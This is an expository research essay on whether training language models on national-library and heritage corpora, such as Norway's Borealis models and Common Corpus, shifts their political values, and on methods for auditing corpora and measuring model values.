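# Do curated national-heritage corpora change the values and dispositions of trained models?

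## Heritage corpora and the claim that they shape a model

A heritage corpus is text for training language models, taken from the collections of a national library, archive, museum or public broadcaster. Libraries get much of this text through legal deposit laws, which require publishers, and in some countries broadcasters, to give libraries a copy of what they publish. Since about 2020, several national libraries have trained models on their collections, and governments have started to fund this work, hoping for models that reflect the nation.

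On 10 August 2026 the National Library of Norway launched Borealis 2.0, a set of models for Bokmål and Nynorsk, the two written standards of Norwegian. The library took Gemma, a family of models that Google lets anyone download, and trained it further on Norwegian text that includes newspaper articles still in copyright. *Norge betalte for teksten, men grunnmodellen er Googles* (Nygård-Hansen, 2026) quotes the library's IT director, Wilfred Østgulen, who told the launch audience that Norway has to work this way if it wants a chance at all.

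The state pays the newspapers for their text every year under a contract that the library signed in December 2025 with Kopinor, which licenses copying on behalf of Norwegian authors and publishers. The contract, *Avtale om bruk av opphavsrettslig beskyttet materiale i trening av norske språkmodeller* (Kopinor, 2026), sets the fee at 45 million kroner for 2026 and ties it to consumer prices from 2027, and neither side can give ordinary notice to leave before January 2028. *Historisk KI-avtale gir norske journalister flere tusen på konto før jul* (Greger, 2026) reports that publishers keep half of the money and pass the other half to the journalists who write, and the library may so far use only text from 2024 or earlier. The culture ministry gives a further 20 million kroner for the training itself, according to its yearly instructions to the library, *Statsbudsjettet 2026* (Kultur- og likestillingsdepartementet,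 2026).

The government's budget proposal of 7 October 2026 funds the second year of the newspaper agreement but does not fund a fully negotiated agreement on books, according to Kopinor's *Halvgjort er ikke velgjort, Lubna!* (2026). In this opinion piece, the heads of Kopinor, the publishers' association and the non-fiction writers' association complain of an abrupt stop. That is a strong phrase for a proposal that still funds the newspaper deal, and the people they represent have fees at stake. Unless parliament adds the money, the library will go on training its models on copyrighted journalism without the copyrighted literature that was meant to follow.

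Paying for the text was new, but the same library had already trained a model on it. In 2021 it released NB-BERT, its first Norwegian language model, trained on digitised books, newspapers and other documents from about two centuries. NB-BERT fills in missing words and helps researchers sort texts. It does not hold conversations, so the question of its opinions hardly came up.

Other countries have similar projects or collections. In 2020 Sweden's national library released a Swedish model built by its research unit, KBLab. In Spain, the Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained its MarIA models on web pages that the Biblioteca Nacional de España had archived. In 2025 Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation and the telecom operator Kyivstar set out to build a national model (one that a country builds or commissions for itself, often called "sovereign"). They too started from Gemma. In Québec,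 a single institution holds the raw material, since Bibliothèque et Archives nationales du Québec is both the legal-deposit library and the keeper of the state archives.

### How archive text gets into a model

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token, or piece of a word, that might come next. It calculates these probabilities using billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which developers set in stages.

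Pretraining is the first stage of training and by far the longest. The weights start at random. A program runs through a very large corpus, compares the model's prediction at each point with the token that follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. This reduces the average of −log p(next token | text so far). Nobody labels sentences as true or decent, and the program scores predictions only against what the writer put next. The result is a base model, which continues text in the manner of its corpus but does not reliably answer questions. If asked for the capital of Norway, it may well produce more quiz questions.

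An archive would most obviously influence a model at this stage. If thousands of articles treat a strong trade union as a normal part of working life, the model becomes more likely to produce text that does the same. But newspapers also print the views of employers, ministers and angry readers, and the formula above rewards accurate prediction of each. A base model therefore learns to write in a range of voices, and the one it uses to answer a given question depends on the question's wording and on later training.

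Continued pretraining applies the same procedure to new text, but starts with an existing model's weights instead of random ones. Researchers call this a warm start. The National Library of Norway's *NB-License* (2026) includes a standard passage for models "warm trained" in this sense, with a blank for the original model's name. The contract with Kopinor expressly excludes any pretraining the original models underwent before the library obtained them.

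Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model example conversations and train it to predict only the assistant's replies. They may then train it with preferences or rewards. A person or another program rates competing answers, and training makes the better-rated kind more likely.

Archive text can enter at any of these points, and in Borealis it has entered at two. The first release, in May 2026, used newspapers only in post-training. The National Library of Norway (2026) reported that it had turned articles into about 10,000 exercises in writing a headline and an opening paragraph. It also released "open" versions of the same models without those exercises. The models with newspaper material did slightly better on some tests, and the library expected larger differences only after proper pretraining on the licensed text. That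 pretraining has begun with Borealis 2.0. *Norwegian language models Borealis and the compute behind it* (2026), from Sigma2, the state company that supplied the computing power, confirms that newspaper text went into both pretraining and fine-tuning.

How much of it went in is on record for one of the models. The model card for NbAiLab's *borealis2-26b-a4b-preview*, which the library's AI laboratory released on 21 August 2026, contains a full word count of the text for continued pretraining. Grouped by origin, the data mixture (the sources in a corpus and the share each one has) looks like this:

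| Source | Words collected | Words in the final mixture | Share of the final mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three large web collections (HPLT, FineWeb-2, FinePDFs) | 28.1 billion | 35.5 billion | 74.6% |
| Licensed newspapers | 3.5 billion | 6.4 billion | 13.5% |
| Scanned library books | 0.4 billion | 0.8 billion | 1.7% |
| Everything else (code, mathematics, Wikipedia, public documents and more) | 3.9 billion | 4.8 billion | 10.2% |

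Even in a model that carries a national library's name, newspapers and books make up only about 15 percent of the text the library added, and most of the rest comes from the open web. The two middle columns differ because the library repeated some of the text. It included its Nynorsk newspaper articles ten times, which raised them from 318 million words to 3.2 billion, about half of the newspaper portion. The library presumably did this for linguistic reasons, since far fewer people write Nynorsk than Bokmål. But Nynorsk is strongest in the rural west, and if the papers there have a distinct outlook, the repetition gives it ten times as much weight per word as the outlook of the Bokmål press.

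The preview is also hard to interpret because it started from a version of Gemma 4 that Google had already post-trained as an assistant. The model therefore reflected Google's idea of how an assistant should talk before the library trained it on Norwegian text and fine-tuned it on example conversations. If the finished model takes a position on parental leave, for example, the cause could be Google's pretraining, Google's post-training, the Norwegian text or the example conversations. Comparing Borealis with Gemma shows the combined effect of the library's two training steps. Isolating the effect of the newspapers would require a model that differed only in leaving them out, and the library has released no such model for Borealis 2.0.

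### Fluency, knowledge, values and persona

People who say that an archive will make a model "more Norwegian" can mean several things. The right to roam illustrates the differences. Norwegian law lets anyone walk across uncultivated land, whoever owns it, and pitch a tent there for up to two nights, provided the tent stands at least 150 metres from the nearest inhabited house. Suppose a user asks a model about this in Nynorsk. The model needs fluency to reply as a Nynorsk writer would, and knowledge of the country to get the 150 metres right.

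Suppose the user then asks whether a landowner *ought* to be able to keep campers out. Fluency and knowledge do not determine the model's answer. A model could recite the rule correctly, add that most Norwegians are fond of it, and then argue that property rights should come first. It would know the norm without endorsing it. Here, a model's values are the positions its answers express about what is right, important or acceptable. This definition leaves open whether there is any conviction behind the answers.

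A model's persona is the stable character it presents in conversation. It is broader than any one value because it consists of many dispositions, or tendencies to behave in a certain way across situations. One answer in favour of the landowner expresses a value. If the model also backs the employer against the employee and the headteacher against the pupil, it has a disposition to side with authority, which a user would notice in conversations unrelated to Norway.

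An archive might change some of these but not others. The first Borealis release shows that much of a persona can come from elsewhere. The library started with a system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user's first message. It trained the models to behave without the prompt as they had with it, a technique it calls prompt baking, and then blended the result with the fine-tuned models. This process used no newspaper articles, and it made the models safer and in most cases slightly worse at their tasks. A tester who found the May models unusually careful or polite could easily be wrong to attribute that to Norwegian text.

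The distinction also affects what counts as success. Sigma2 reports that its chief executive opened her launch speech with the example of a ninth-grader who asks a chatbot for help with homework, and who should get an answer in Norwegian from a model that understands Norwegian schools. Those goals concern fluency and knowledge. The results that the library published in May cover language tasks, knowledge, instruction following and safety. A model can improve on all of these without any change in its values, such as its view of whether homework is a good idea.

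### The promise and the worry

Supporters of national models claim more than good grammar, though how much more varies. The library and Kopinor write in the contract that the models are to "mirror" Norwegian experience and knowledge production. The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) comes closest to a causal claim. It argues in *Large Language Models for Norwegian Contexts* that models whose training data mainly reflect English-speaking cultures will naturally behave in ways that mirror those cultures. Nina Teigland of the Language Council of Norway makes a political argument that the Nordic region should develop its own models because its countries' interests do not always coincide with those of the big technology companies (Teigland (2026), in *Norden sammen for bedre språkmodeller*). The newspapers' trade association, Mediebedriftenes Landsforening, makes a more modest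 claim. In *Ny språkmodell trent på innhold fra norske aviser lansert* (2026), it gives the aim as AI that builds on Norwegian languages, culture and knowledge of Norwegian conditions.

Few of these statements mention values outright. They use words like "culture" and "experience", which a reader can take to mean either knowledge of brown cheese and the tax return or something much deeper. The claim worth testing is the deeper one, that training on national text gives a model the nation's values.

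Critics of state-backed models accept the same mechanism but fear that it will give the model the state's values. In Norway a ministry commissions the models, a state institution chooses the text and the treasury pays. In its instructions for 2026, the Kultur- og likestillingsdepartementet says that cultural policy should support basic values such as democracy and freedom of expression, and asks the library to see its work in that light. It asks only for Norwegian and Sámi language models, and does not say what they should favour. This is weak evidence of an attempt to steer them. The worry is easier to understand under a less liberal government, and NTNU itself points to how the Chinese model DeepSeek handles Chinese political issues. Whether choosing text for an archive amounts to steering a model is a separate question, which depends on who chose the text and by what rule.

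The two claims can be hard to tell apart. In a country where most people trust the government, a model that leans towards the public and one that leans towards the state will give the same answer to many questions. It is more useful to test the model on questions where the public and the state have disagreed. In 1994, for example, the Norwegian government recommended joining the European Union and 52 percent of voters said no. A model with the nation's values at that time should lean towards no, and one with the state's values towards yes. The model could also reflect the values of the press, whose editors and columnists wrote much of the text and may not agree with either the public or the state.

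Supporters and critics both assume that the text changes a model's values. The Norwegian project only has evidence about quality, from the library's earlier Mímir experiment, in which newspapers and books made its models better. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that measures a model's values with and without a national archive. The effect could be too small to detect after all the training Google had already done. It could also be real and please neither camp, because an archive holds what people printed over many decades, and a model that absorbed its values might express views that most Norwegians no longer hold.

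## Finding out what an archive contains and who selected it

Before a country's writing reaches a model through a national library, editors, legislators, librarians, scanning teams, rights holders and finally the engineers who assemble the training corpus all decide what to leave out. If a model picks up values from an archive, they come from the text that remains. Anyone testing for this first has to work out which text was included and what the model would have trained on instead.

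### Six rounds of selection

Publishers and broadcasters make the first selection of what an archive can contain. Most people in any period publish nothing, and those who published in the nineteenth century were mostly educated men, so a corpus from that time has little writing by farmhands and maids. Publishers and broadcasters also partly decide which language varieties are recorded. Norwegian rules require the public broadcaster, NRK, to use a minimum amount of Nynorsk, and in 2025 NRK fell short on radio and online, according to State Media Monitor's *Norwegian Broadcasting Corporation (NRK)*. Sometimes the government makes the selection. During the German occupation of 1940–45, Norway's legal newspapers printed what the censors allowed, while resistance papers circulated in secret, so the legal press of 1942, for example, is a poor guide to what Norwegians thought that year.

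Legislators are the next group to shape the archive, because they write the deposit laws. In one way, deposit involves the least judgment of any stage, since the library has to take publications regardless of their quality. But these laws cover publications, not letters, diaries or most of what people said aloud. Norway's present deposit law, which includes broadcasts, dates only from 1989. Older collections therefore contain little dialect or everyday speech.

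What survives after that depends on librarians' budgets and on luck. Cheap newsprint and pamphlets crumble sooner than well-bound books, so more of what better-off readers bought survives.

Library managers and their funders then decide what to scan. The National Library of Norway set out in 2006 to digitise everything it holds, which leaves little room for selection. A library with less money must prioritise, and its choice of genre or period carries over into any corpus built from the scans. Software then converts the page images into text through optical character recognition (OCR), which makes more errors on Gothic type, narrow columns and faded ink than on a modern paperback. If a model builder later discards badly read pages, old newspapers will be removed disproportionately.

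Copyright probably has the largest effect on the age of the text. In most of Europe it lasts for 70 years after the author's death. Knut Hamsun published the novel *Markens grøde* in 1917 but lived until 1952, so the book stayed in copyright through 2022. A builder who uses only public-domain text still gets a great deal of it, but nearly all of it is old. For *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025), the project team identified 983,004 of 1,075,899 scanned Harvard Library volumes as public domain and released those. Open Future's *European Books Data Commons* (2026) outlines a similar plan for millions of books from libraries across Europe.

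Builders who want recent text have to ask rights holders for it, so rights holders help decide what the corpus contains. Brygfjeld (2025), in slides on the National Library of Norway's negotiations, lists the type and age of the content among the principles that the two sides had to settle before they discussed money. Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* explains that the builders of GPT-NL, a Dutch national model, use only text they have explicit permission to use and exclude open-web crawls and Wikipedia on principle. This is considerate towards authors, but it may skew the corpus towards publishers with lawyers who can sign a licence, such as large newspaper groups, and away from sources such as defunct protest magazines, which have nobody left to grant permission.

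Libraries can also give some developers more access than others, though at least one denies doing so. In the online discussion *Tech Company GLAM collection training requests* (Padilla, 2026), Steven Claeyssens of the Dutch national library rejected a claim that the library had restricted commercial AI training on its major digital collections while opening the same material to a government-backed Dutch model. He wrote that all these parties can get access to the library's public-domain material.

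The model builder makes the last selection and can reverse some of the earlier ones. The National Library of Norway did this by repeating its Nynorsk newspapers ten times. A builder can also delete whole genres or remove pages whose language offends modern readers.

For most of Europe, the information needed to trace these choices is only now being gathered. In July 2026 the Conference of European National Librarians (CENL) asked every European national library for one coordinated answer about its text datasets and their use in AI. CENL's request, *Text Datasets and AI Models* (2026), defines a text dataset as anything that allows computational reuse beyond ordinary browsing of single items. This includes both open downloads and controlled access for approved researchers. Several similar collections may count as one dataset, so the number of datasets would be a poor measure of how much text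 a model builder can obtain.

*Text Datasets and AI Models in European National Libraries* (Lu, Ridge and Moreux, 2026) presents an excerpt of early results, and CENL plans a white paper on how libraries create, publish, govern and reuse text datasets. The subjects CENL has announced do not include political content, so anyone who wants to know which way a library's corpus leans politically will probably have to audit the text.

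### Common Corpus, an archive in the open

Readers can examine the last few selections in Common Corpus, because its builders have published both the text and their methods. The French company PleIAs assembled it from material that is out of copyright or under a permissive licence. In *Common Corpus*, Langlais, Rosas Hinostroza and colleagues (2025) count about 2 trillion tokens, of which 886 billion, or 44 percent, are in Open Culture, the part made up of books and periodicals from heritage collections. That share is about three times the share of newspapers and scanned books in the Borealis mixture.

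Much of Open Culture dates from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and some is older. The builders took text only from institutions in the United States or the European Union, and ran their own rights checks where they could not rely on the institution's guarantee. Common Corpus as a whole is not strictly a national corpus. Almost half of it is in English and 14 percent is in French. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center used the French part of Open Culture as the main French dataset for its Salamandra models, so they learned much of their French from old books and newspapers.

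The scanned text needed a lot of repair. In one example from Langlais and colleagues, their tool scored the quality of the machine-read text at 59 percent, while the French national library estimated 85 percent. The first figure is based on short runs of characters or words and the second on single valid words, but the lower score suggests how much cleaning the text still needs. PleIAs wrote a correction program based on Llama 3, a model Meta released in the United States in 2024. The program usually stays close to the original, but on badly damaged pages it may in effect write new text, so some sentences in the "historical" corpus may come as much from the model as from the original author.

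The builders also deliberately changed the content. They trained a classifier to find violence, abuse, and harmful language about race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, and disability. They then removed the offending documents or had software rewrite them without the harmful language. They sensibly wanted to keep models from repeating slurs from old texts, but this filtering seriously complicates research on values. It targets attitudes to women and to other peoples, where one would expect an old archive to differ from the modern web. If a model trained on Common Corpus had quite modern views on these subjects, that would not show that old text has no effect, because the filter might have removed the passages that would have had one.

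### How to audit a corpus for political content

Nobody can read a trillion words, so an auditor draws a sample, has a classifier label each document, and checks the classifier against human judgment. The most thorough audit of this kind is *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025). It covers English text, mostly from the web, and no national archive, so it is useful here mainly as a method and a baseline.

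The researchers chose OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three families of open models whose pretraining data do not overlap. They set aside code and mathematics, then drew a uniform random sample from each corpus, usually of 200,000 documents. Two language models labelled each document left, right or neutral, and one of the two settled disagreements. The neutral label covered both recipes and balanced political reporting.

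| Text | Used for | Left | Right | Left documents per right document | Correlation with the model's stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | Later pretraining of OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 |
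| Example conversations | Post-training of OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 | 0.96 |
| Preference data | Post-training of OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 | 0.93 |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by between 1.66 and 6.29 to one. The highest ratios were in post-training data. In the pretraining corpora, which are the natural comparison for an archive, the ratio never exceeded 2.55 to one, and about 95 percent of documents had no detectable lean.

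On news articles that people had already rated, the classifier found 75 percent of the right-leaning pieces but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones, which would make the left look smaller than it is. A more worrying error is that it also labelled 14 percent of the neutral articles as leaning left or right. That rate must be much lower on ordinary web pages, because the classifier labelled only 6 percent of Dolma 3. But if it wrongly labelled even 2 percent of neutral pages, roughly a third of the "political" documents in Dolma 3 would be mistakes. Counting pages by news outlet showed a lean in the same direction, although 74 of the 94 outlets on the list leaned left.

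Ceron and colleagues then asked whether the models take the same positions as their training data on eight policy issues, such as expanding the welfare state, restricting migration, and law and order. A second classifier judged whether each document supported or opposed the policy. If S documents support it and O oppose it, the corpus has a stance of (S − O)/(S + O). With 300 in favour and 100 against, its stance is 0.5.

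To get a matching score for the models, they used 239 statements from online voting guides in seven European countries, for example that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. They gave each model six versions of every statement, including a negation and a reversal, with 12 different instructions and 30 repeats, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. A model that always agrees scores near 1, one that always disagrees near −1, and one whose answers vary near 0.

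The two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.88, which is much weaker evidence of an effect than it looks. Each correlation uses only eight points, one per issue, and the one for Pythia, which often failed to give a valid answer, was not statistically significant. More importantly, the stances in the four pretraining corpora are themselves highly correlated, at 0.96 on average, so OLMo would probably match Falcon's training data about as well as its own. The result is consistent with training text shaping political stances, but something else that these models have in common could produce much the same result. Ceron and colleagues stress that they have found an association, and that altering the data might not shift a model's behaviour in proportion.

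An archive could provide the contrast that is missing here if its political content really differs from the web's. To find out, an auditor would have to change the method. The classifier's instructions define the two sides by the American parties and offer "death tax" and "pro-choice" as clues, which wouldn't help classify a Norwegian editorial from 1905. Party names can also mislead, since Norway's Venstre, whose name means "Left", has governed alongside the Conservatives. The auditor should sample each decade and each type of publication separately, because otherwise the newspapers that published the most will dominate the sample. The auditor should also count each text as many times as it is used in training.

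For much of the twentieth century, most Norwegian newspapers had open ties to a political party. Someone with the list of titles could add up the words from Labour, Conservative and Liberal papers and compare the totals with election results. This shortcut would be crude, but it would not rely on a language model's output to define what is neutral.

### Who controls the source

Another kind of audit starts from the publisher instead of the text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the web text used in training comes from state media. Li and colleagues matched outlets listed by State Media Monitor, a research project on state and public media, to 1,183 web addresses, then extracted every page from those addresses in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two widely used web collections. Their dataset, WorldStateMedia, has 118 million articles from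 136 countries in 114 languages. About half are repeat copies from later crawls, which they kept because models are trained on those copies too.

"State media" here includes the BBC and NRK. State Media Monitor's *The State Media Matrix* sorts outlets into seven types by who funds them, who owns them and appoints their boards, and who decides what they report. Li and colleagues merged the seven types into two groups, "controlled" and "independent", based on the last of these criteria. NRK belongs to the state, which elects most of its board and supplies about 97 percent of its income, but it counts as independent because its journalists make their own editorial decisions. In September 2026 State Media Monitor moved NRK to a different type to reflect its funding, but the new type is also independent.

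The independent group is therefore quite mixed. Of the 606 outlets in Media and Journalism Research Center's *Global Findings of State Media Monitor 2025 Published* (2025), 512 were captured or controlled and only 19, not including NRK, met the strictest standard of independence. For a heritage corpus built from a public broadcaster's archive, the two-way split between independent outlets and the rest shows whether a government dictated the news, which is the most urgent question, but not whose outlook the journalists had.

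In English, state media of all kinds make up only 0.2 to 0.6 percent of pages. The share is far higher in some smaller languages:

| Language | Pages in FineWeb-2 | Share from state media | Part of that share from "controlled" outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.21 million | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 586,000 | 7.0% | 95.5% |
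| Norwegian Bokmål | 38.1 million | 1.6% | 0% |

The Uyghur figure is striking, but it amounts to only about 30,000 pages, and many of them come from outlets with no label. Nor does "controlled" have to mean controlled by Beijing. State Media Monitor moved the US Agency for Global Media into the controlled group in 2025, and that agency funds Radio Free Asia, whose Uyghur service has long criticised the Chinese government. Some of the controlled Uyghur pages could come from there. An auditor who wanted to know what a Uyghur model might absorb would have to look at the articles as well as the labels. (Chinese state-scripted news does turn up in multilingual training corpora, as other researchers have found.)

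### What the archive would replace

The Norwegian rows in the table matter for Borealis because the library used FineWeb-2 as one of its web sources. Unless the library removed those pages, the model has probably already been trained on a good deal of NRK text, especially in Nynorsk. Web text has also been selected, by site owners, search-friendly publishers, crawlers and filters, so it is not a neutral background to which an archive adds a national viewpoint.

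Those selections can also change quickly. Among English state-media pages, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year, but the 2022 labels give a similar rise, from 33 to 82 percent. They attribute the last steep increase, which began in late 2024, to publishers blocking web crawlers. Pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, while those from controlled outlets mostly remained. If the same is happening to newspapers in general, a licensing deal like Norway's may mainly restore journalism that web collections have lost.

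An archive's share of the corpus can also understate its share of the political text. Licensed newspapers supply 13.5 percent of the words in the Borealis mixture. If 30 percent of newspaper text and 6 percent of the rest were political, newspapers would supply about 44 percent of the mixture's political text. The 30 percent is a guess, and the 6 percent is close to what Ceron and colleagues found in Dolma 3. The calculation leaves out whatever political text Gemma had already been trained on.

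Whether this changes the model depends on how much the newspapers differ from the text they replace. If both lean the same way to the same degree, the swap should leave the model's political lean about the same, however political the newspapers are. An old and unfiltered archive would probably differ more from the web than last year's newspapers do. The Norwegian library could measure the difference before training anything by running the same audit on its web text and its newspapers. It could start with the datasets from its earlier Mímir experiment, which it put together with and without such material.

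## Choosing a measure of values, political lean and persona

An audit of that kind compares texts, so finding out whether the newspapers changed a model requires questioning the model itself. A researcher can have it tick a box, state percentages, write an essay or decide what somebody should do in an invented situation, and the choice of method can easily affect the result more than an archive does.

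A researcher can learn whether an archive changed a model's values by comparing the model with one trained without the archive. To learn whether the change made the model more Norwegian, the researcher also needs a record of what Norwegians think.

### Survey questions

The usual record of people's values is the World Values Survey, which has asked about religion, family, work and politics since 1981. Its seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, covers 66 countries, with more than 1,000 respondents in each. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, selected 144 opinion questions and compared the answers of models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 with those of respondents in each country.

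Such a comparison requires percentages from the model as well. A researcher can ask the same question many times and count the answers, read off the probability that the model gives each option, or ask the model to state percentages. Liu and colleagues had the models state percentages, because earlier research had found this came closest to human surveys. This is a risky choice for an archive, because a model that states percentages is describing a population, which it can do accurately whatever its own answers would be. Counting repeated answers comes closer to measuring values.

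The scoring is simple. Take a question with three possible answers and these invented numbers:

| | Agree | Neither | Disagree | Distance from the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 50% | 30% | 20% | |
| Model A | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.20 |
| Model B | 60% | 25% | 15% | 0.10 |

The distance, called the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences. For model A that is ½ × (0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 0.20, so a fifth of its answers would have to change to match the population. If the options have an order, as they do here, many researchers prefer the Wasserstein distance, which also depends on how far each answer has to move. On a scale from 0 to 1, it is 0.15 for A and 0.075 for B.

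Model B looks 0.10 closer to the population than model A. But suppose that rewording the question without changing its meaning shifts A's answers by 0.12. A's distance could then be anything from 0.08 to 0.32, so A might come out closer than B, and the gap between them is not evidence about their training. Using more questions helps if the shifts are random, since a hundred independent shifts of that size would average out to about 0.012, but not if the wording pushes every answer the same way.

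Distances between countries give these scores a scale. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) measured distance as the average squared difference between answers, which was 0.009 between the United States and Britain and 0.069 between Germany and Iran. When a small Mistral model explained its reasoning before answering, its distance from American answers was 0.022 if its replies were sampled and 0.188 if it always used the most probable next word. Depending on which method was used, the model was either about as close to Americans as another Western public or much further from them than Iranians are from Germans.

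A model can also match a population's average answers while combining opinions in unusual ways. People who want religion to play a larger part in society, for example, may also be more likely to think that mothers of small children should stay at home. Libovický measured how well the models reproduced such correlations. In the setting where the Mistral model's average answers were closest to Americans', its pattern of correlations differed from theirs by 1.62, while the patterns of any two human populations differed by at most 0.95.

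A model's survey scores can rise because it has learned facts about a country, even if its own views have not changed. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, asked four models 101 survey questions in several ways. When they asked GPT-5.4 to predict how a person from a given country would answer, its distance from the real answers fell by 0.073. When they only asked in the country's language, the distance rose by 0.005. Newspapers print opinion polls, so training on an archive could easily make a model better at predicting Norwegians' answers without changing its own. Wedgwood and colleagues also report separately how far the answers moved and whether they moved towards the human ones, and an archive study has to answer both questions.

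### The Inglehart–Welzel map

Many studies reduce the survey to a two-axis map designed by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and covers religion, obedience and family norms. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance and participation. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the map's ten indicators as happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, the acceptability of homosexuality, the acceptability of abortion, national pride, an index of political priorities and an index of personal autonomy.

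To place a model on the map, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, calculate its average answer to each question, subtract the average of all survey respondents, and divide by the respondents' standard deviation. They then flip signs where necessary, so that a higher score always means more secular or more self-expressive, and average the results for each axis. In another invented example, if respondents rated the acceptability of abortion at 4 out of 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 3, a model that answered 7 would score +1 on that item. Other researchers weight the items by how strongly they vary together, so coordinates from different papers may not be comparable.

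The map could show whether old newspapers had made a model more religious or more deferential. It doesn't cover trade unions or the European Union, and it may be a poor test of recent Norwegian text in particular. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) tested twelve models, and all ten that could be placed on the map landed in the self-expression half. Norway is also far into that half, so a model's answers can resemble Scandinavian ones somewhat without the model being trained on much Norwegian text.

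Nguyen and Ahmad also compared noise with signal for each model and question. The noise was the spread across repeated runs plus the spread across 30 versions of the instructions, and the signal was the spread between models. The noise exceeded the signal in 49 of 117 cases, or 42 percent. A friendly or combative tone moved one model by up to 2.4 map units, about the distance between some countries, and another by only 0.11. Most of these models were small, and some were old, so the exact figures may not carry over to current ones. Two models whose training data differ only by an archive would give a weaker signal than twelve unrelated models. But they would probably react similarly to a change of tone, so asking both identically worded questions and subtracting one model's scores from the other's should remove some of the noise.

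Some models never get a position because they refuse to answer. Under all 30 versions, Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions on abortion and homosexuality, which are two of the questions that best separate countries. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) reports that newer models' refusal rates on European Social Survey questions range from 0.8 percent for one Mistral model to 20.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. If training on an archive made a model refuse less often, its average could move even if the answers it already gave stayed the same.

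### Political questionnaires and written answers

Political questionnaires cover policies and parties more directly. Ceron and colleagues used statements from European voting guides, and Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, took their baseline from the national election surveys of Britain, the United States and Australia. Researchers can use these sources to compare a model with actual voters, provided the issues fit the country. A Norwegian test should cover the wealth tax, oil exploration and wolves, and could leave out gun control.

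A questionnaire can make a model take a position that it would not take when writing freely. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used both multiple-choice questions and requests for text to test seven open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) on the same topics. The models took the same side of an issue in both formats in 70.6 percent of cases. In the rest, a questionnaire would mislead someone who wanted to know what the model writes.

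Written answers need a judge. In a paired comparison, two models answer the same request, and a person or a third model decides which answer is, say, more favourable to trade unions. The judge should not know which model wrote which answer, and should see each pair in both orders, because some judges favour whichever comes first. If the archive makes no difference, each model should win about half the time. With 400 independent comparisons, chance alone will usually leave the result between 45 and 55 percent. This method can detect differences in emphasis and tone that tick-box questions cannot, but only on the dimension the judge was told to assess.

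A judge model can also check whether another model helps both sides of a debate equally. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had a model grade 12,318 pairs of texts, each with one text arguing for a position and one against. Lopsided pairs were most common on gender, immigration and climate change. Three judges agreed on that pattern, but the share of pairs they rated lopsided ranged from about 3 to 14 percent. The exact share matters less for an archive study, since the same judge would grade both models. A worse problem is that the judge may have learned its idea of the political centre from American text, so Norwegian readers with different party loyalties should also grade a sample.

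### Scenarios and persona

Scenario tests describe a situation and ask what someone should do. They suit dispositions such as siding with authority, because a researcher can vary the setting while keeping the conflict the same. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to turn a model's choices in scenarios into positions on the Inglehart–Welzel map by rescaling the probability of an answer to the range of the matching survey question.

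For *The Culture Within* (2026), Arif, Danisman and colleagues wrote 9,261 scenarios about documented customs in 75 countries. In one, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the documented custom is to open it later. Three models picked the documented behaviour in 75.6 to 87.3 percent of cases when they were told the country and given two options. When the same models had to write their own advice, two judge models found that it fitted the custom in only 58.2 to 74.5 percent of cases.

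Multiple-choice scores overstate how well models do in open conversation, as Arif and colleagues conclude, but some of the gap is probably due to guessing. A model that knows nothing still gets half of all two-option questions right. If the models guessed whenever they did not know the custom, they knew it in 51, 67 and 75 percent of cases. Their written advice fitted it in 58, 63 and 75 percent. This correction is crude because models also fall back on habits, but it is still a good reason not to compare the raw percentages.

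A scenario also has to be hard enough that models respond to it differently. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports almost identical value profiles for ten models from different developers and countries, with correlations close to 1. The models may share those values, or the scenarios may have an answer that any well-mannered assistant would give. Either way, a test on which ten unrelated models agree is unlikely to separate two related ones. Scenarios also show only what a model says it would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a model's answers are weak evidence of what it will do when it acts as an agent, and points out that people's answers and actions can differ too.

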